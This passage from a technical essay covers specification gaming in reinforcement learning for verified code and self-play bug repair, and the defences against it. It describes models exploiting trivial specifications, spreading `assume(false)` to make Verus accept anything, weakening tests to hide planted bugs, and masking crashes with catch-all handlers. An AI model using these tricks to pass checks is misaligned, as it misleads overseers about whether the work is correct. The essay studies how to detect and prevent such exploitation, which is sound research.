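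The tasks came from *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which gives examples of underspecified problems. In one, a function that combines two lists only has to return a list of the right length, and the numbers in it can be anything. Tan then had a language model remove unfaithful, revealing and trivial tasks, which reduced the set from 2,334 tasks to 1,149. On the remaining tasks, held-out reward peaked at 24.7% and fell to 9.7% by the end of the run. The filter also removed easy tasks, so the lower scores don't measure the earlier exploitation either.

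The simplest defence is to reject trivial specifications, which place no constraint on the code. *SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write specifications, gives no reward for a postcondition that is always true or a precondition that is always false. Otherwise, a trivial specification that verifies could score higher than a meaningful one that doesn't. But this check catches only the most obvious cases. *Re:Form* (2025) analysed 115 failures and found 60 weak specifications but only four trivial ones.

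AlphaVerus uses a stronger defence, in effect an adversary for specifications. A model tries to satisfy each translated specification with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty list, and the loop discards the specification if Verus accepts the program. Simple rules also ban statements that bypass the proof. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed these filters, one program used `assume(false)`, which makes Verus accept anything, and soon all new programs used it because the loop reused accepted programs as examples.

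Even so, some weak tasks may have survived in PSV's starting collection. *ExVerus* (2026) reports that many Dafny2Verus tasks had conditions that made the programs trivial to verify, and it keeps only 67 after a language model reviewed them. PSV's results on that collection therefore deserve less weight than its MBPP results. The MBPP tasks follow *AutoVerus* (2024), which left out 67 candidates because they needed no proof annotations.

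None of these defences detects a specification that is strong but describes the wrong task. Detecting one requires examples of what the task's author meant. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) had models write specifications for 581 Codeforces problems. It turned each specification into a program, then tested whether the program accepted legal inputs and correct outputs and rejected illegal inputs and wrong outputs. The test cases included inputs that contestants had written to break each other's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, and the other leading models on 51% to 58%. Newer models may do better. A language model acting as judge missed 26% of the failures that these tests caught.

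Specifications in this form could also help an adversary, because they could reject a wrong output even when the program doesn't crash. *AxDafny* (2026) checks programs with both proofs and ordinary contest tests in its evaluation. If a verified program fails the tests, that suggests the specification is flawed, unless the tests are wrong or the program exceeded the time limit.

### Existing code as the anchor

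Self-play SWE-RL (SSR), the system from Meta in which one model plants bugs and repairs them, takes its anchor from real software. Wei and colleagues give the model a project with its code and everything needed to run it, but no bug reports and no instructions for running the tests. The bug-writing role submits a change that plants a bug, a second change that weakens the tests to hide it, a list of test files, a script that runs them and a program that reads the results. SSR then makes seven checks:

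1. The test files exist in the original project and include every file that the second change weakens.
2. The results can be read as a pass or a failure for each test.
3. Enough tests pass on the original code.
4. The bug changes enough files.
5. Enough of the passing tests fail once the bug is in place.
6. Some of those tests pass again after the weakening.
7. Restoring any one of the changed files makes at least one failing test pass.

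The fifth check ties the bug to behaviour that the original code had and its tests confirmed, so the model can't invent a wrong expected output. The seventh excludes irrelevant changes, but it also rejects a bug in which two files must be restored together before any test passes.

SSR gives the repairing role the original text of the weakened tests as its specification. Before scoring a repair, SSR restores the original test files, so the model can't improve its score by editing them. It also deletes the project's history, where the model could otherwise find the correct code. SSR can also turn a failed repair into a new task, which gives the model bugs more like those that programmers make.

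A bug that fails any check earns −1, and a valid bug that all or none of the eight attempts repair earns −0.8. Otherwise the reward is 1 − 1.8s, where s is the share of successful repairs. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the average reward for a valid bug is

1 − 1.8q − 1.8(1 − q)⁸

This peaks at a success rate of about 26%, the same as for Absolute Zero's proposer with eight attempts. The repairing role earns +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise.

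SSR gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, it outscored a model trained on the same projects with human-written bug reports and tests. The benchmarks describe problems in English, which SSR's tasks never did, so familiarity with the format doesn't fully explain the gain.

If a project's original code is wrong but passes its tests, SSR will train the model to restore the error. Wei and colleagues also show that validity checks can't force a very capable bug writer to be useful. It could plant code that fails at random and then scramble the project so thoroughly that nobody could find it. It could also stick to one kind of task and keep adjusting the difficulty, for example by setting longer and longer multiplications. They recommend drawing on many real projects and keeping the bug writer close to its original instructions, instead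 of training it until it finds its best strategy.

### Detecting drift during training

An anchor can weaken without anybody noticing, so a developer also needs measurements that the loop doesn't train on.

| Measurement | Sign of trouble | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out ground-truth tests | it falls, or stays flat while training scores rise | faults on inputs that those tests lack |
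| The loop's own score minus held-out accuracy | the gap widens | flaws that both scores share |
| New solvers on old tests | the pass rate falls | mistakes shared by the testers at every stage |
| Old solvers on new tests | they pass as often as new solvers do | new tests with wrong expected outputs |
| Nearby-case probes | accuracy falls on cases close to a corrected mistake | mistakes nobody thought to probe |
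| Share of tests discarded | it rises or falls sharply | illegal inputs that some programs tolerate |
| Share of programs with catch-all handlers | it is higher among selected programs than among all candidates | crashes hidden in other ways |

Held-out tests no longer measure the model fairly if they influence any choice, including which version to keep. A developer who picks the version with the best held-out score needs another set to evaluate it. The size of the set also limits how small a change it can detect. With 500 problems and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 2.2 points, so a small drop after one round is little evidence that the model got worse.

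The gap can give an earlier warning. In Pu and colleagues' leaking-gate experiment, it nearly tripled while accuracy barely changed. In Tan's first run, the average reward at step 430 was 59.5% on training tasks and 58.1% on held-out ones. By step 500, it was 75.2% and 53.9%, a clear sign of overfitting. But the small gap at step 430 did not reveal that the model was exploiting weak specifications, because the held-out tasks had the same weakness. The held-out answers should therefore come from a different kind of anchor than the one used in training.

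Tan's logged outputs became much shorter early in the run and then hardly changed from one checkpoint to the next. This pattern also suggests a shortcut, but a model that has found a good short solution would produce it as well.

Results from matches between old and new versions of the solver and adversary should be interpreted together. If new solvers pass the old tests and old solvers fail the new ones, both roles have probably improved. If new solvers fail old tests that earlier solvers passed, the solver may be forgetting or cycling. If old solvers do as well as new ones on the new tests, those tests no longer measure progress. A reference program should check the new tests first, because a wrong expected output would make a correct old solver look weak.

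*AdverMCTS* (2026) pits an attacker against a solver while searching for a program. It plots the running total of useful corner cases the attacker has found beside the solver's pass rate on hidden tests, and both rise. But a running total can never fall, so the pass rate provides most of the evidence of progress. The number of new discriminating tests in each round would show sooner if the attacker had stalled.

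A short script is safer than the model for writing nearby-case probes. Chauhan and colleagues used a script, which let them catch the replacement rule that the planted model's own tasks would have missed.

In a loop like ACE, the number of discarded tests may rise because of illegal inputs or a shared fault, and may fall just because more programs hide their errors. The developer has to read a sample of the discarded tests to find the cause.

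Some catch-all handlers are legitimate, so counting them is less informative than disabling the handlers in the selected programs, rerunning the adversarial inputs and counting the crashes that reappear. This would expose the version of program C that hides the crash with a handler, but not the version that avoids the crash without one.
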